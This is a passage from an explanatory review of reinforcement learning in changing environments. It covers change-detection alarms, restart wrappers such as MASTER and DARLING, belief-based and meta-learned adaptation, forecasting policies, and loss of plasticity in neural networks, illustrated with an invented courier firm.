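Here x is 1 for an on-time delivery and 0 for a late one. The 0.9 is the normal on-time rate, and the 0.1 is a slack that keeps occasional late deliveries from building up in G. A late delivery adds 0.8 to G and an on-time one subtracts 0.2, but G never falls below zero. At the normal rate, the average change per delivery is 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.1, so G stays near zero. If the rate drops to 70%, the average change is 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.2 = +0.1, so G climbs and reaches a threshold of 5 after about 50 deliveries.

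A lower threshold gives faster alarms but more false ones. The last column of the table gives the exact average for independent deliveries at the normal rate.

| Threshold | Deliveries until the alarm after a drop to 70% | Deliveries between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 30 | About 900 |
| 5 | About 50 | About 19,500 |
| 7 | About 70 | About 400,000 |

At 1,000 deliveries a day, the firm would restart its agent unnecessarily about once a day with a threshold of 3, about once every three weeks with 5, and about once a year with 7. Raising the threshold by 2 delays detection by only 20 deliveries and makes false alarms about 20 times rarer. If the agent needs weeks to relearn after a restart, a high threshold is clearly better.

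The slack determines which changes the alarm can catch. If the on-time rate drops only to 80%, the average change in G is zero, so the alarm sounds only after a chance run of late deliveries. A slow decline can therefore do a lot of damage before it is detected. False alarms would also be more frequent than in the table, because real deliveries aren't independent and one rainy evening makes many couriers late together.

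Unlike the cumulative sum, the generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test doesn't need the normal rate in advance. Like Li and colleagues' test for logged data, it tries every possible change point, and it raises an alarm if two separate averages fit the data much better than one. Suppose the firm has 500 deliveries at 90% on record before the drop to 70%. With the threshold formula that Gerogiannis and colleagues use for a run of 50,000 episodes, the GLR alarm comes after roughly 140 late-period deliveries. The delay is longer than the cumulative sum's, partly because the test has to estimate both rates and partly because this threshold allows far fewer false alarms.

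### Can a method do without advance knowledge?

Windows, schedules and simple alarms all depend on knowing in advance a number that describes the change. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, removed this requirement with MASTER, a wrapper that adapts a suitable learner for fixed environments to changing ones. With L changes and a budget of V, they derived a loss of order min(√(LT), V^(1/3)·T^(2/3)) in most settings, which is the best possible rate, and MASTER does not need L or V as inputs.

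MASTER runs copies of the learner on many time scales. It divides time into blocks whose lengths are powers of two, and each block into slots of every smaller power of two. In each slot, a new copy starts with some probability. At any moment, the copy with the shortest slot acts and the others pause, so new copies keep checking the estimates of long-running ones.

Two tests use the results. One signals a change if a copy's average reward is far above the lowest estimate so far of the best achievable reward, which suggests something has improved. The other signals a change if the estimates have exceeded the actual rewards by far more than learning errors can explain, which suggests something has got worse. Either signal restarts the whole procedure.

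Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, examined how large those gaps have to be. Rewards and estimates both lie between 0 and 1, so no gap can exceed 1. For a million steps, their formulas give a threshold of at least 15.6 for the test for improvements and at least 5.2 for the test for deteriorations, so neither test can fire.

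They conclude that MASTER needs at least 1.24 billion steps before its detection can work, which would take a firm with 1,000 orders a day about 3,400 years. This is somewhat overstated, because the figure applies to the test for improvements. Their own lemma implies that the other test could begin to fire at around 80 million steps, though 80 million orders would still take the firm more than two centuries. They also show that MASTER's guaranteed limit on the loss exceeds the total reward available until at least 4 × 10¹⁴ steps.

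Their experiments ran five-action bandits for 100,000 steps and averaged the results over 4,000 runs. MASTER declared no changes in any setting, and its losses resembled those of an algorithm that restarted at random on 5% of steps. A bandit algorithm with a GLR alarm declared 8.3 changes on average when there were 10, and 69 when there were 101. When the changes were very small, it declared only 1.2 out of 10. Versions that made no forced trials of neglected actions lost even less reward, which suggests that such trials can lose more reward than they gain when the agent already explores enough.

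This critique concerns only the constants in MASTER's guarantee, but the error that the same three researchers later reported in *DARLING* (April 2026) affects the guarantee's growth rate. MASTER flips all of a block's coins at the start. A lemma in the proof uses the probability that a copy starts at a given time, on the condition that the block is still running. Whether the block is still running depends on earlier alarms, which depend on the coins, so the condition changes the probability. *DARLING* calls the bound invalid in its main text, but its appendix leaves open that someone could prove the bound in a completely different way.

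DARLING, the wrapper that Gerogiannis and colleagues propose as a replacement, separates detection from learning. In most episodes, an ordinary learner runs undisturbed. At regular intervals, DARLING inserts a probing episode with random actions and uses the results only to look for changes. It keeps a separate record of the rewards and next states for every combination of state, action and step, applies a GLR test to each record, and restarts the learner when any test detects a change. They prove that in environments with abrupt changes, the loss grows at the best possible rate, provided that random actions reach every state often enough and that changes are far enough apart for the probes to detect each one.

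Experiments compared DARLING with MASTER and several methods that need advance knowledge on ten benchmarks of 50,000 episodes, with up to 659 changes on average. DARLING earned the most reward in every setting with abrupt changes, even though almost all the experiments violated the assumptions of the proof.

Detection probably doesn't explain this result. In the combination-lock benchmark, which has ten states, two actions and five steps, the paper's formula prescribes one probing episode in about 5,200, or ten in the whole run, so no record can contain more than ten observations. Even the clearest possible change in ten observations, five zeros followed by five ones, scores 6.9 on the GLR test, below the threshold of 8.9. Unless the experiments probed more often than the formula prescribes, DARLING never restarted on that benchmark, and its advantage must have come from something else, perhaps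 a better base learner. So DARLING may share MASTER's problem at practical scales. A designer who borrows the idea should choose the probing rate by calculating how many observations it takes to trigger an alarm.

### Letting values decay

All of these methods forget according to the age of the data or the result of a test. Space-sampled Value Decay, which Störck and colleagues introduced in June 2026, targets values that the agent has stopped checking. At each update, the method draws random states s from the whole state space and pulls their values towards a baseline b:

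Q(s, a) ← (1 − κ)·Q(s, a) + κ·b

The forgetting rate κ is small. New experience keeps correcting the values of states the agent visits, while the values of other states drift towards b. With κ = 0.01 and b = 0, an unvisited value of 40 falls to about 15 after 100 such updates. For a neural network, the method adds this pull towards b as an extra term in the training loss. It needs neither restarts nor an alarm.

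Störck and colleagues also work out when forgetting helps. Suppose the invented agent's estimate for a neglected district was wrong by 2 at the last visit, and the true value can move by up to 0.1 per step. After τ steps, the estimate may be wrong by as much as 2 + 0.1τ. If the baseline is 10 away from the true value, the old estimate has the smaller worst-case error for the first 80 steps, and after that the baseline does. Under their bound, it is therefore best to keep the old estimate unchanged until that point and then drop it entirely. These quantities are unknown in practice, so Störck and colleagues use gradual decay as a compromise.

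The baseline also affects exploration. A neutral b stops the agent from relying on outdated high estimates, but gives it no reason to return to a district that used to be bad. A high b makes neglected districts look attractive, so the agent goes back to check them. A courier firm would then pay for regular trips to districts that may still be poor.

On all six drifting problems described earlier, adding value decay improved the base algorithm and beat periodically resetting the network. It also gave the best average rank, although PPO had the highest return on three of the problems. In practice, value decay mainly requires a way to sample plausible states. This is easy for a robot arm with known joint limits but hard for camera images, because random pixels almost never form a scene that could occur.

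## Building policies that infer or forecast current conditions

Windows and restarts discard outdated experience, so the agent has to learn again from new data. An agent that has already learned how its environment varies can skip much of this relearning, because it only has to infer which known condition holds now or forecast where a trend is heading. However, such an agent depends heavily on the range of changes in its training data.

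### Keeping a belief over hidden conditions

A hidden-condition model assumes that the environment is in one of a few conditions, each with its own rewards and transition probabilities, and that the agent can't see which. Theorists call this a contextual MDP or, if the hidden quantity is a number such as the friction of a road, a hidden-parameter MDP. From past data, the agent learns what each condition looks like and how much each action is worth in it. While running, the agent maintains a belief, which is a probability for each condition. It updates the belief with Bayes' rule by multiplying each condition's old probability by the probability of the latest outcome under that condition, then rescaling so the results add up to 1.

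Suppose the invented courier firm knows two conditions. In normal traffic 10% of deliveries are late, and in a storm 40% are. The agent starts with a 10% belief in a storm, and then one delivery arrives late:

P(storm | late) = (0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.04 / 0.13 ≈ 0.31

A second late delivery would raise the belief to 0.64, while an on-time one would lower it to 0.23.

The agent can choose the action with the highest average value, weighting each condition by the probability it currently assigns to it. If bikes make 5 deliveries an hour in normal traffic and 1 in a storm, and vans make 4 and 3, vans are better once the probability of a storm exceeds one third. The agent therefore keeps using bikes after one late delivery and switches to vans after two in a row.

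The model must also allow for the condition to change. Otherwise, 200 deliveries in normal traffic would push the estimated probability of a storm below 1 in 10²⁰, and the agent would need about 150 stormy deliveries to reverse that estimate. The usual remedy is to assume a small chance that the condition changes at each step. With a 1% chance per delivery in either direction, the estimate settles at about 3% during a run of on-time deliveries, and the agent switches to vans on average seven deliveries after a storm begins.

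The cumulative-sum alarm from the previous section, with a threshold of 5, would need about 25 deliveries to detect the same storm. It would give far fewer false alarms than the belief, which would wrongly cross one third about once every 70 deliveries. But the belief-based agent's false switches usually last only a delivery or two, whereas a false alarm makes the alarm-based agent relearn everything. The belief-based agent also has a storm policy ready when it correctly detects a storm.

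This method fails when the true condition isn't on the list. Suppose a marathon closes the city centre and 16 of 20 deliveries are late. The agent becomes more than 99% sure there is a storm, because a storm explains the delays far better than normal traffic does, and sends vans into closed streets. But even in a storm, 16 or more of 20 deliveries would be late only about 3 times in 10,000. A designer should therefore check whether the data are plausible under the best-fitting condition, and fall back on ordinary relearning if they aren't.

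### Training for fast adaptation

A list of conditions becomes impractical when weather, demand and vehicle wear all vary together. Meta-learning instead trains an agent on many related tasks so that it needs only a little experience of a new one. One version looks for starting parameters θ from which a single learning step achieves a lot:

1. Pick a training task and run a few episodes, τ, with the parameters θ.
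2. Take one learning step, θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ; τ), where L is the loss on those episodes and α is the learning rate.
3. Run new episodes with θ′ and measure the return.
4. Adjust θ, across many tasks, so that the return in step 3 improves.

The training thus rewards how well the agent performs after adapting, and its performance before adapting matters only indirectly.

Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues applied this idea to changing environments in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (2017). They treated change as a sequence of tasks and trained the learning step on one task to give good results on the next, so that it could anticipate typical changes. In one test, a simulated robot wrestled the same opponent for several rounds, and the opponent improved between rounds. Given only a few episodes, the meta-learned agents adapted more efficiently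 than agents that only reacted to each change. Meta-learners also did best in a population of robots that learned and competed.

Tests of adaptation usually involve changes that resemble those in training. *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (2025) points out that most studies evaluate adaptation only within narrow domains, and proposes generating training tasks with fully random transitions and rewards. Training on a wider range of tasks makes the agent less likely to encounter an unfamiliar condition, but it probably also slows adaptation, because the agent must rule out more possibilities before it can act with confidence.

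### Adapting through the input

In-context reinforcement learning keeps the agent's parameters fixed after deployment, unlike the meta-learning version above. The agent adapts only through its context, the history of states, actions and rewards in its input. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the trained network as implementing a reinforcement learning algorithm each time it processes its input. The network is usually a transformer, the design behind most language models, which calculates how much weight to give each part of its input.

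Algorithm distillation, one of two well-known ways to train such a network, starts by running an ordinary learning algorithm on many tasks and storing the histories, from the unskilled first episodes to the skilled last ones. A transformer then learns to predict each action from everything that came before it. To predict well across a whole history, it has to reproduce the improvement as well as the final behaviour, so on a new task it uses its own early mistakes to choose better actions later. According to *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025), the transformer can need less experience than the algorithm it imitates.

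A decision-pretrained transformer is trained on examples that each contain a sample of interactions from one task, a current state, and the best action in that state. It learns to infer the task from the sample and act accordingly. This training requires knowing the best action in every training task, which is feasible in a simulator but rarely with a company's logs.

Both methods can produce a network that relies too heavily on old data. If no training task ever changes midway, everything in the context stays valid, and the network does not learn to discount any of it. Run and Ding therefore recommend training histories in which useful evidence later becomes wrong and the correct action goes against the best old examples.

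### What recent experiments found

Rentschler and Roberts trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model from 2024, on the frozen-lake game described earlier. The model never saw the map and had to find a route to the goal by trial and error. Its training data came from 250 maps, and the map changed every 20 to 40 episodes within a single context. On 50 new maps, its average reward rose about tenfold over a few dozen episodes, without changes to its parameters. They also report that when the map changed, the model adapted by giving more weight to recent episodes.

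The tenfold rise overstates how much the model learned from its context. In the test, all of the model's moves were random at first, and the random share fell to zero over the first 20 episodes, so some of the gain came from ending the random moves. A better comparison would be with the same model without its history.

Without this forced exploration, the model performed poorly. It had learned to use evidence but not to gather it, which is a serious weakness after a change, when the old evidence is wrong. Rentschler and Roberts call the findings "proof-of-concept" in the published version of the paper. Run and Ding, citing other studies, likewise report that language models with fixed parameters often need written summaries or a separate algorithm to explore reliably.

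Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, tested how far adaptation extends beyond the training range. In each round, a transformer chose among ten actions described by 32 features. The rewards followed a wave, so features that raised the reward in one half of a cycle lowered it in the other. The training cycles lasted 200, 100, 67 and 50 rounds.

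| Length of the test cycle | Relation to training | Result over 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 56 rounds | Within the training range | The transformer beat the standard algorithms |
| 40 rounds | Shorter than any training cycle | The transformer no longer beat them |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few examples of very fast change. The transformer lost its lead when the cycle was only ten rounds shorter than the shortest one in training.

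The baselines were also fairly weak. They were two standard bandit algorithms for fixed environments, LinUCB and Thompson sampling, each tested alone and inside MASTER. With its published thresholds, MASTER cannot raise an alarm within 200 rounds, so none of the four baselines could detect the change unless the experiments used lower thresholds. A baseline with a well-chosen sliding window would have been a harder test.

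Chen and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently large transformer can achieve the best possible growth rate of dynamic regret. They show that a transformer can imitate MASTER, and they then use Wei and Luo's bound for MASTER, so the proof is affected by the error that Gerogiannis and colleagues reported in that bound. The theorem also requires at least on the order of T³ log T training histories for a run of T rounds. For 200 rounds, this is about 42 million histories times an unspecified constant, while the experiment used 100,000 histories for each cycle length.

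### When old history misleads

Run and Ding describe several ways that outdated records in the context can do harm. An agent may copy what worked in an old episode even though it would now fail, or a large amount of old history may outweigh a few new results. An agent that retrieves similar past situations from a database can make the same mistake, because two situations can look alike even though the rewards have changed.

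A proposed test measures the harm from outdated records by giving the same agent two contexts after a change. One contains only current evidence, and the other adds excellent records from before the change. Any drop in return with the second context is then due to the old records. These records should be strong because an agent can easily ignore weak ones, which would make it look more robust than it is.

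Language-model agents that keep written notes have a similar problem. Suppose the invented firm's agent summarised a year of feedback as "customers want speed above all". If customers later come to prefer a reliable time slot, the note will sound as convincing as before, but it doesn't show when it was true or what evidence it came from. Run and Ding suggest dating the notes, and withdrawing or restoring them as new feedback arrives.

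Network design may provide part of the remedy. *Learning to Adapt* (Qin, Jiang and Zhu, 2026) analyses a form of gated attention, in which the gates can shrink the influence of older inputs and so act as a learned rate of forgetting. The theory covers predicting a moving target from examples, but not choosing actions. For agents that act, Run and Ding list the effect of outdated evidence in a limited context as an open theoretical problem. They also find no shared standard, as of July 2026, for reporting how well such agents handle change.

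### Forecasting a policy's performance

The methods so far infer current conditions. But if conditions follow a trend, a policy that suits today's conditions will already be slightly out of date when the agent uses it. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) addresses this lag with an algorithm called Prognosticator. The algorithm uses logged data to estimate how much reward any candidate policy would have earned at each time in the past. It then fits a curve to these estimates, extends it into the future, and adjusts the policy to maximise the forecast reward.

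In an invented example, the courier firm compares two dispatch plans by their estimated deliveries per courier-hour and fits a straight line to each.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Average | Forecast for week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Plan B | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Weight in the forecast | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | | |

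Plan A has the better average and is still ahead in week 5, but plan B is forecast to do better in week 6. An agent that discards old data would switch only after plan B had overtaken plan A.

The bottom row shows the weight a straight-line forecast gives to each of the five weeks. The earliest weeks have negative weights, so a plan gets a better forecast if it did worse in those weeks. This explains Chandak and colleagues' surprising observation that minimising performance on some of the past data can help. In three simulated problems, Prognosticator was more robust to change than two methods that adapted as they went along.

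Forecasts are more sensitive to noise than averages are. With these weights, and equal and independent errors each week, the random error of the forecast is about 2.3 times that of the five-week average. Both plans' actions must also occur often enough in the log, or the estimated curve for the untried plan will be little better than a guess.

Forecasts do the most damage when a trend reverses. Suppose plan A declined only because of the school holidays. When they end in week 6, plan A returns to 10 and plan B falls back to 3.5. A firm that follows the forecast then loses 6.5 deliveries per courier-hour, whereas it would have chosen plan A if it had used the simple average. A seasonal curve could predict the reversal, but only if the log covers enough earlier holidays. The agent can also cause a reversal. If plan B improves because few couriers use it, moving everyone to plan B may end the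 trend.

### Deciding how often to retrain

The environment keeps changing while an agent trains. Lee, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most theory ignores this by assuming the environment changes once per episode, however long the agent trains between episodes. In their example, a robot must reach a moving box within ten seconds, and each policy update takes one second. If the robot observes the box ten times, it can predict the box's position well but has time for only one update between observations. If it observes the box four times, it can make three updates each time and learn a nearly optimal policy for the position it predicts, but that prediction is less accurate.

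Their method, ProST, balances these two errors:

1. After each episode, observe a noisy measurement of whatever is changing, such as the position of the box.
2. Forecast its next value from the most recent measurements.
3. Build a model of the rewards and transitions expected at that value.
4. Train the policy in this model until the next episode starts.

ProST chooses the training time that minimises an upper bound on dynamic regret. The bound combines the loss from an unfinished policy, which shrinks with more training, and the loss from an inaccurate forecast, which grows as observations become less frequent. In three simulated robot tasks, ProST earned more reward than four standard methods did.

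As a simplified example, suppose the invented firm retrains its agent every Δ hours. It loses 8/Δ deliveries an hour because the policy is unfinished, and another 0.5Δ because the city has changed since the last data were collected. Retraining every hour loses 8.5 deliveries an hour, and retraining every 12 hours loses 6.7. The best interval is 4 hours, which loses 4 deliveries an hour. If the city changed four times as fast, the second term would be 2Δ, the best interval would halve to 2 hours, and the loss would double to 8. Faster change calls for more frequent retraining, but retraining can't remove all of the extra loss.

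ProST relies on the strong assumptions that a measurable quantity fully describes the change and that the agent observes this quantity, with some noise, after every episode. Lee and colleagues argue that other methods can estimate the quantity when it is hidden, but errors in that estimate carry over into the forecast. ProST also fixes its schedule before the first episode, based on how fast the environment changes. If change later speeds up, the agent will retrain too rarely.

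### When to forget, infer or forecast

The choice depends on what the designer knows about the change and what the past data cover.

| What the designer knows | Approach | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| The cause is visible, such as the hour or a published road closure | Add it to the state | Whether the live system receives the information in time |
| A few conditions keep returning, and the log covers each of them | Infer the condition with a belief | Whether recent outcomes are plausible under any known condition |
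| Conditions vary in many ways, but a simulator can reproduce them | Use meta-learning or in-context learning | Performance under faster changes than in training, and with outdated records in the context |
| A trend lasts much longer than the time between retrainings | Forecast | Whether forecasts made at past dates would have beaten assuming no change |
| The change is new, permanent or unexplained | Forget, with a window or a restart | Whether the agent still explores enough to relearn |

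A designer can also combine these approaches. The invented firm could add the hour to the state, keep a belief over normal and storm traffic, and switch to a sliding window whenever neither condition plausibly explains the last 20 deliveries. If the marathon became an annual event, the firm could use its data to add a third condition to the model.

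## Keeping a neural network able to learn

Discarding old data, inferring the current condition and forecasting a trend all assume that the agent can still learn from the data it receives. A neural network that trains for a long time on changing data can lose skills it once had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. It can also become less able to learn new ones, which is called loss of plasticity.

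The hypothetical courier agent would show forgetting if, after a summer of learning to use bikes, it handled the first snow worse than it had the previous winter. It would show loss of plasticity if it adapted to a new road layout more slowly than a newly initialised network would. *AltNet* (2025) defines loss of plasticity by this comparison.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure can worsen the other. Freezing most of a network's weights protects old skills but leaves few weights free to learn new ones. Resetting all the weights restores the network's ability to learn but destroys every skill it had.

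### What changes inside the network

Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. With ReLU, a common choice, the unit outputs zero whenever the sum is negative. Training calculates a gradient, which measures how the error would change with each weight, and uses it to adjust the weights to reduce the error.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found three changes that accompany loss of plasticity:

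- **Inactive units.** If a ReLU unit outputs zero for every input, its gradient is also zero, so training cannot adjust its incoming weights. In a test with 800 successive image tasks, up to 25% of the units died in this way.
- **Growing weights.** Large weights can make the error much steeper in some directions than in others. A learning rate small enough for the steep directions is then very slow in the flat ones.
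- **Collapsing features.** The outputs of a layer come to vary along only a few directions, so many units carry the same information. The effective rank measures this as exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is direction i's share of the total strength. Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% and the others 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

These may be symptoms more than causes. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, increased loss of plasticity in the same test while leaving all three measures close to their usual values. *AltNet* still describes the precise cause as unknown.

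### The 2024 experiments and a 2026 re-test

In one experiment published in *Nature*, Dohare and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart, such as cats and houses. Every task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images, and the difficulty stayed the same. The network classified up to 88% of test images correctly in early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

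In a second experiment, a network was trained on 100 classes of images, added five at a time. It kept training on the earlier classes so that forgetting would not affect the result. Earlier training helped at first, but after 40 classes the network became less accurate than one retrained from scratch, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

The third experiment used PPO to train a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. Every 2 million steps, the friction between its feet and the floor changed to a random value between 0.02 and 2. Standard PPO did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Dohare and colleagues attribute this collapse to both failures, since the agent forgot a good way of walking and then couldn't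 relearn it. Experiments with such robots typically stop after 3 million steps, just before the collapse begins.

In October 2026, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues offered a different explanation for the ant in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. PPO sets the force at each joint by drawing a random value centred on the network's output. The spread of these draws, σ, determines how much the agent explores, and it tends to shrink during training. They prove that, under certain conditions, the gradients grow at least as fast as 1/σ and the steepest curvature of the error at least as fast as 1/σ². If σ falls to a tenth of its value, the curvature becomes about a hundred times steeper, and a learning rate that was safe before can ruin the policy.

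In 100 repeats of the ant experiment, the remedies that had prevented the collapse also kept σ larger. When standard PPO was made to follow the values of σ recorded under one of these remedies, it earned about as much reward as the remedy itself. On this benchmark, then, the remedies seem to work mainly by preserving exploration.

Steep curvature explains the collapse but not the whole failure to adapt. Reducing the learning rate in proportion to σ² prevented the collapse, but the reward stayed slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the other methods. The image experiments involve no exploration, so their evidence for loss of plasticity still holds.

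Grieco and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to reach targets, then locked its base joint and continued training. When they reset σ to its initial value, the arm learned the altered task within 100 training iterations. They then tested one policy per method on a real arm with 50 targets. The policy trained with the reset scored 0.045 on average, and the others about −0.01. Restoring exploration is a simple first repair because it leaves the weights alone, although the extra random actions can be harmful outside a simulator.

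### Repairing the weights

Continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues introduced, replaces little-used units while training continues:

1. Score each unit by a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. Exempt new units until they have had a set number of updates.
3. At each update, replace a tiny fraction of the remaining units, starting with the lowest scores. Give each replacement random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so that at first it doesn't affect the network's output.

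The method replaces about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units, at a replacement rate of 1 in 100,000. It eliminated the loss of plasticity in the 100-class experiment. On the 5,000th two-class task, a network trained with it reached its best accuracy after about ten passes through the data, while a fresh network needed about 125.

The method can cause forgetting because its scores reflect only current data. For example, the units that the invented courier agent needs for snow may look useless in July. The method was also sensitive to the replacement rate on the ant, where Dohare and colleagues combined it with a penalty on large weights. When Grieco and colleagues tested the final ant policies without random noise, this combination received 20% less reward than the weight penalty alone.

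That penalty, L2 regularisation, pulls every weight towards zero. It stopped the ant's decline only at a strong setting, which also kept the agent from finding better ways to walk. Another option is to pull weights towards their starting values. In a network that started from random weights, this limits their growth while preserving some of their initial variety. In a pretrained language model, it also preserves earlier skills.

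In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this idea as a single repair between two stages of training. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a language model imitates example answers, and the second is reinforcement learning (RL). They compared a 4-billion-parameter model after 2 and after 32 passes through the examples. Longer training raised its score on a mathematics test from 15.2% to 15.8%, but the model then gained much less from reinforcement learning. Its score before the second stage therefore didn't show how much it could still learn.

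Their repair sets each weight to

θ = α·θ_trained + (1 − α)·θ_start

With α = 0.5, a weight that had moved from 0.2 to 1.0 goes back to 0.6. The method also restores the original values of the units most responsible for overconfident answers. Liu and colleagues report that the method consistently improved the results of reinforcement learning on overtrained models. But the formula shrinks every learned change, including useful ones.

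A periodic reset goes further and reinitialises all or part of the network, then retrains it from the replay buffer. Unlike a restart for statistical reasons, it keeps the data and discards the network. Performance drops until the network has relearned, and an agent with little stored data, such as one trained with PPO, has to start over. If the reset comes soon after the environment changes, most of the data in the buffer still comes from the old environment. Reset Deep Ensembles, which *AltNet* describes, keeps several networks and resets one at a time. This should reduce the drop in performance, but the designer has to train every network.

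### Choosing which experience to replay

Replaying old experience helps prevent forgetting, but it can dilute new experience. In a buffer that never discards anything, the latest of k episodes makes up only 1/k of the data. After 1,000 shifts, the latest shift is 0.1% of what the invented courier agent replays. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the new data's contribution to the gradient shrinks at the same rate.

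They therefore sample each record with a weight of max(w_min, 1 − age/T). If T is 1,000 shifts and w_min is 0.1, a record from 500 shifts ago has half the weight of a new one, and records more than 900 shifts old have a tenth. This raised scores by 13.7% to 30.1% on video games and simulated robots, though the rules of these environments stayed fixed. A designer who expects old conditions to return should set w_min high enough for the agent to keep practising them.

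Age is a poor guide when only part of the environment changes. After a bridge closes, the courier agent's records of trips that never crossed the river remain useful. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments*, try to separate such records with a method called DEER:

1. Train a small classifier to tell the latest rewards from those just before them. If it succeeds well enough, declare a change.
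2. For each old record, estimate how much the change has altered the value of its action, d. Give the record a priority of 2/(1 + e^|d|), which is 1 if the value is unchanged and about 0.24 if it has moved by 2.
3. Among new records, first favour those whose values changed most. As the rewards settle, shift towards those that the agent predicts badly.

Duan and colleagues tested DEER on four simulated robots, changing friction and joint damping halfway through training. On a running robot, with a change twice the standard size, DEER earned an average reward of 9,856, compared with 8,044 for the best competing method and 5,204 for prioritised replay, a standard method that favours badly predicted records. After a change, many badly predicted records are out of date, so prioritised replay keeps training the agent on the old environment. With no change, all the methods performed about equally.

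Each run had only one change, so the experiment doesn't show whether DEER preserves plasticity over many changes. DEER's alarm may also be unreliable early in training, because rewards change both when the policy improves and when the environment changes.

Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) make a stronger claim for replay in *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*. When they processed replayed data with transformers, loss of plasticity disappeared in regression, classification and the evaluation of fixed policies. None of these tasks requires an agent to explore, and the ant results suggest that exploration is a large part of the difficulty.

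### Using uncertainty to keep learning

In PPO, a second network, the critic, predicts the expected return from each state. *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2025) introduced evidential proximal policy optimisation (EPPO), in which the critic also estimates how uncertain it is. A change in the environment should raise this uncertainty, which increases the critic's training error and keeps its weights changing. EPPO can also add a bonus for uncertain actions, as upper-confidence-bound methods do.

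Akgül and colleagues used two simulated robots and 15 runs per setting. In one set of tests, friction changed every 500,000 steps. In the other, selected joints gradually lost all their strength and then regained it. The table gives the average return over all of training, with the better of two versions of the bonus.

| Test | PPO | EPPO without the bonus | EPPO with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
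| Changing friction | 2,406 | 2,658 | 2,962 |
| Weakening joints | 2,133 | 2,643 | 2,828 |

The bonus accounts for over half of the gain when friction changes, but only about a quarter when joints weaken. EPPO took about 1% more computing time than PPO. Its main drawback is the tuning it needs, since the results are sensitive to the size of the bonus and to how strongly training regularises the critic. Akgül and colleagues did not check whether the uncertainty estimates were accurate.

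### Evidence from language models

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in a repeating cycle. After each cycle, they trained a temporary copy of each model on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly it learned. Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in the 83-million-parameter model.

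They estimate that the decline begins after about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83 blocks of 5 billion tokens (word fragments), where P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion parameters, the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens, but this extrapolates well beyond the largest model they tested. The effects were small, typically a percent or two. Three smaller models lost plasticity even when all eight languages were mixed throughout, so the loss does not require abrupt changes. None of the internal measures, including inactive units and weight size, consistently tracked the decline.

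Forgetting is a more familiar problem in language models. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less of it than supervised fine-tuning does. Chen, Razin and colleagues found the same in *Retaining by Doing* (2025) and attribute the difference to training on the model's own answers. In a test on a 3-billion-parameter model, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the original model, but that it learned the new task more slowly.

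Developers also try to prevent forgetting directly. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing original training data and the model's own earlier outputs into the new data. Another common method is to penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's answer probabilities have moved from the original's. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this penalty lowers the best achievable accuracy whenever the original model is imperfect, because it also discourages moving away from wrong answers.

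The size of this loss depends partly on which form of the divergence the penalty uses. Suppose a model starts with 20% correct answers, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the penalty has a weight of 0.1. The best trade-off is 92% correct with the forward form, which heavily penalises dropping any answer the original model gave, and above 99.9% with the reverse form. The paper's alternative penalises only changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers, so the model can stop giving wrong ones without penalty.

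Experiments on this trade-off have had mixed results. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found penalty settings that greatly reduced forgetting without slowing the new task. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), however, tested protective methods in successive stages of reinforcement learning and found that they either worked only partly or reduced the gains on the new task.

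### Recognising the failure in a running agent

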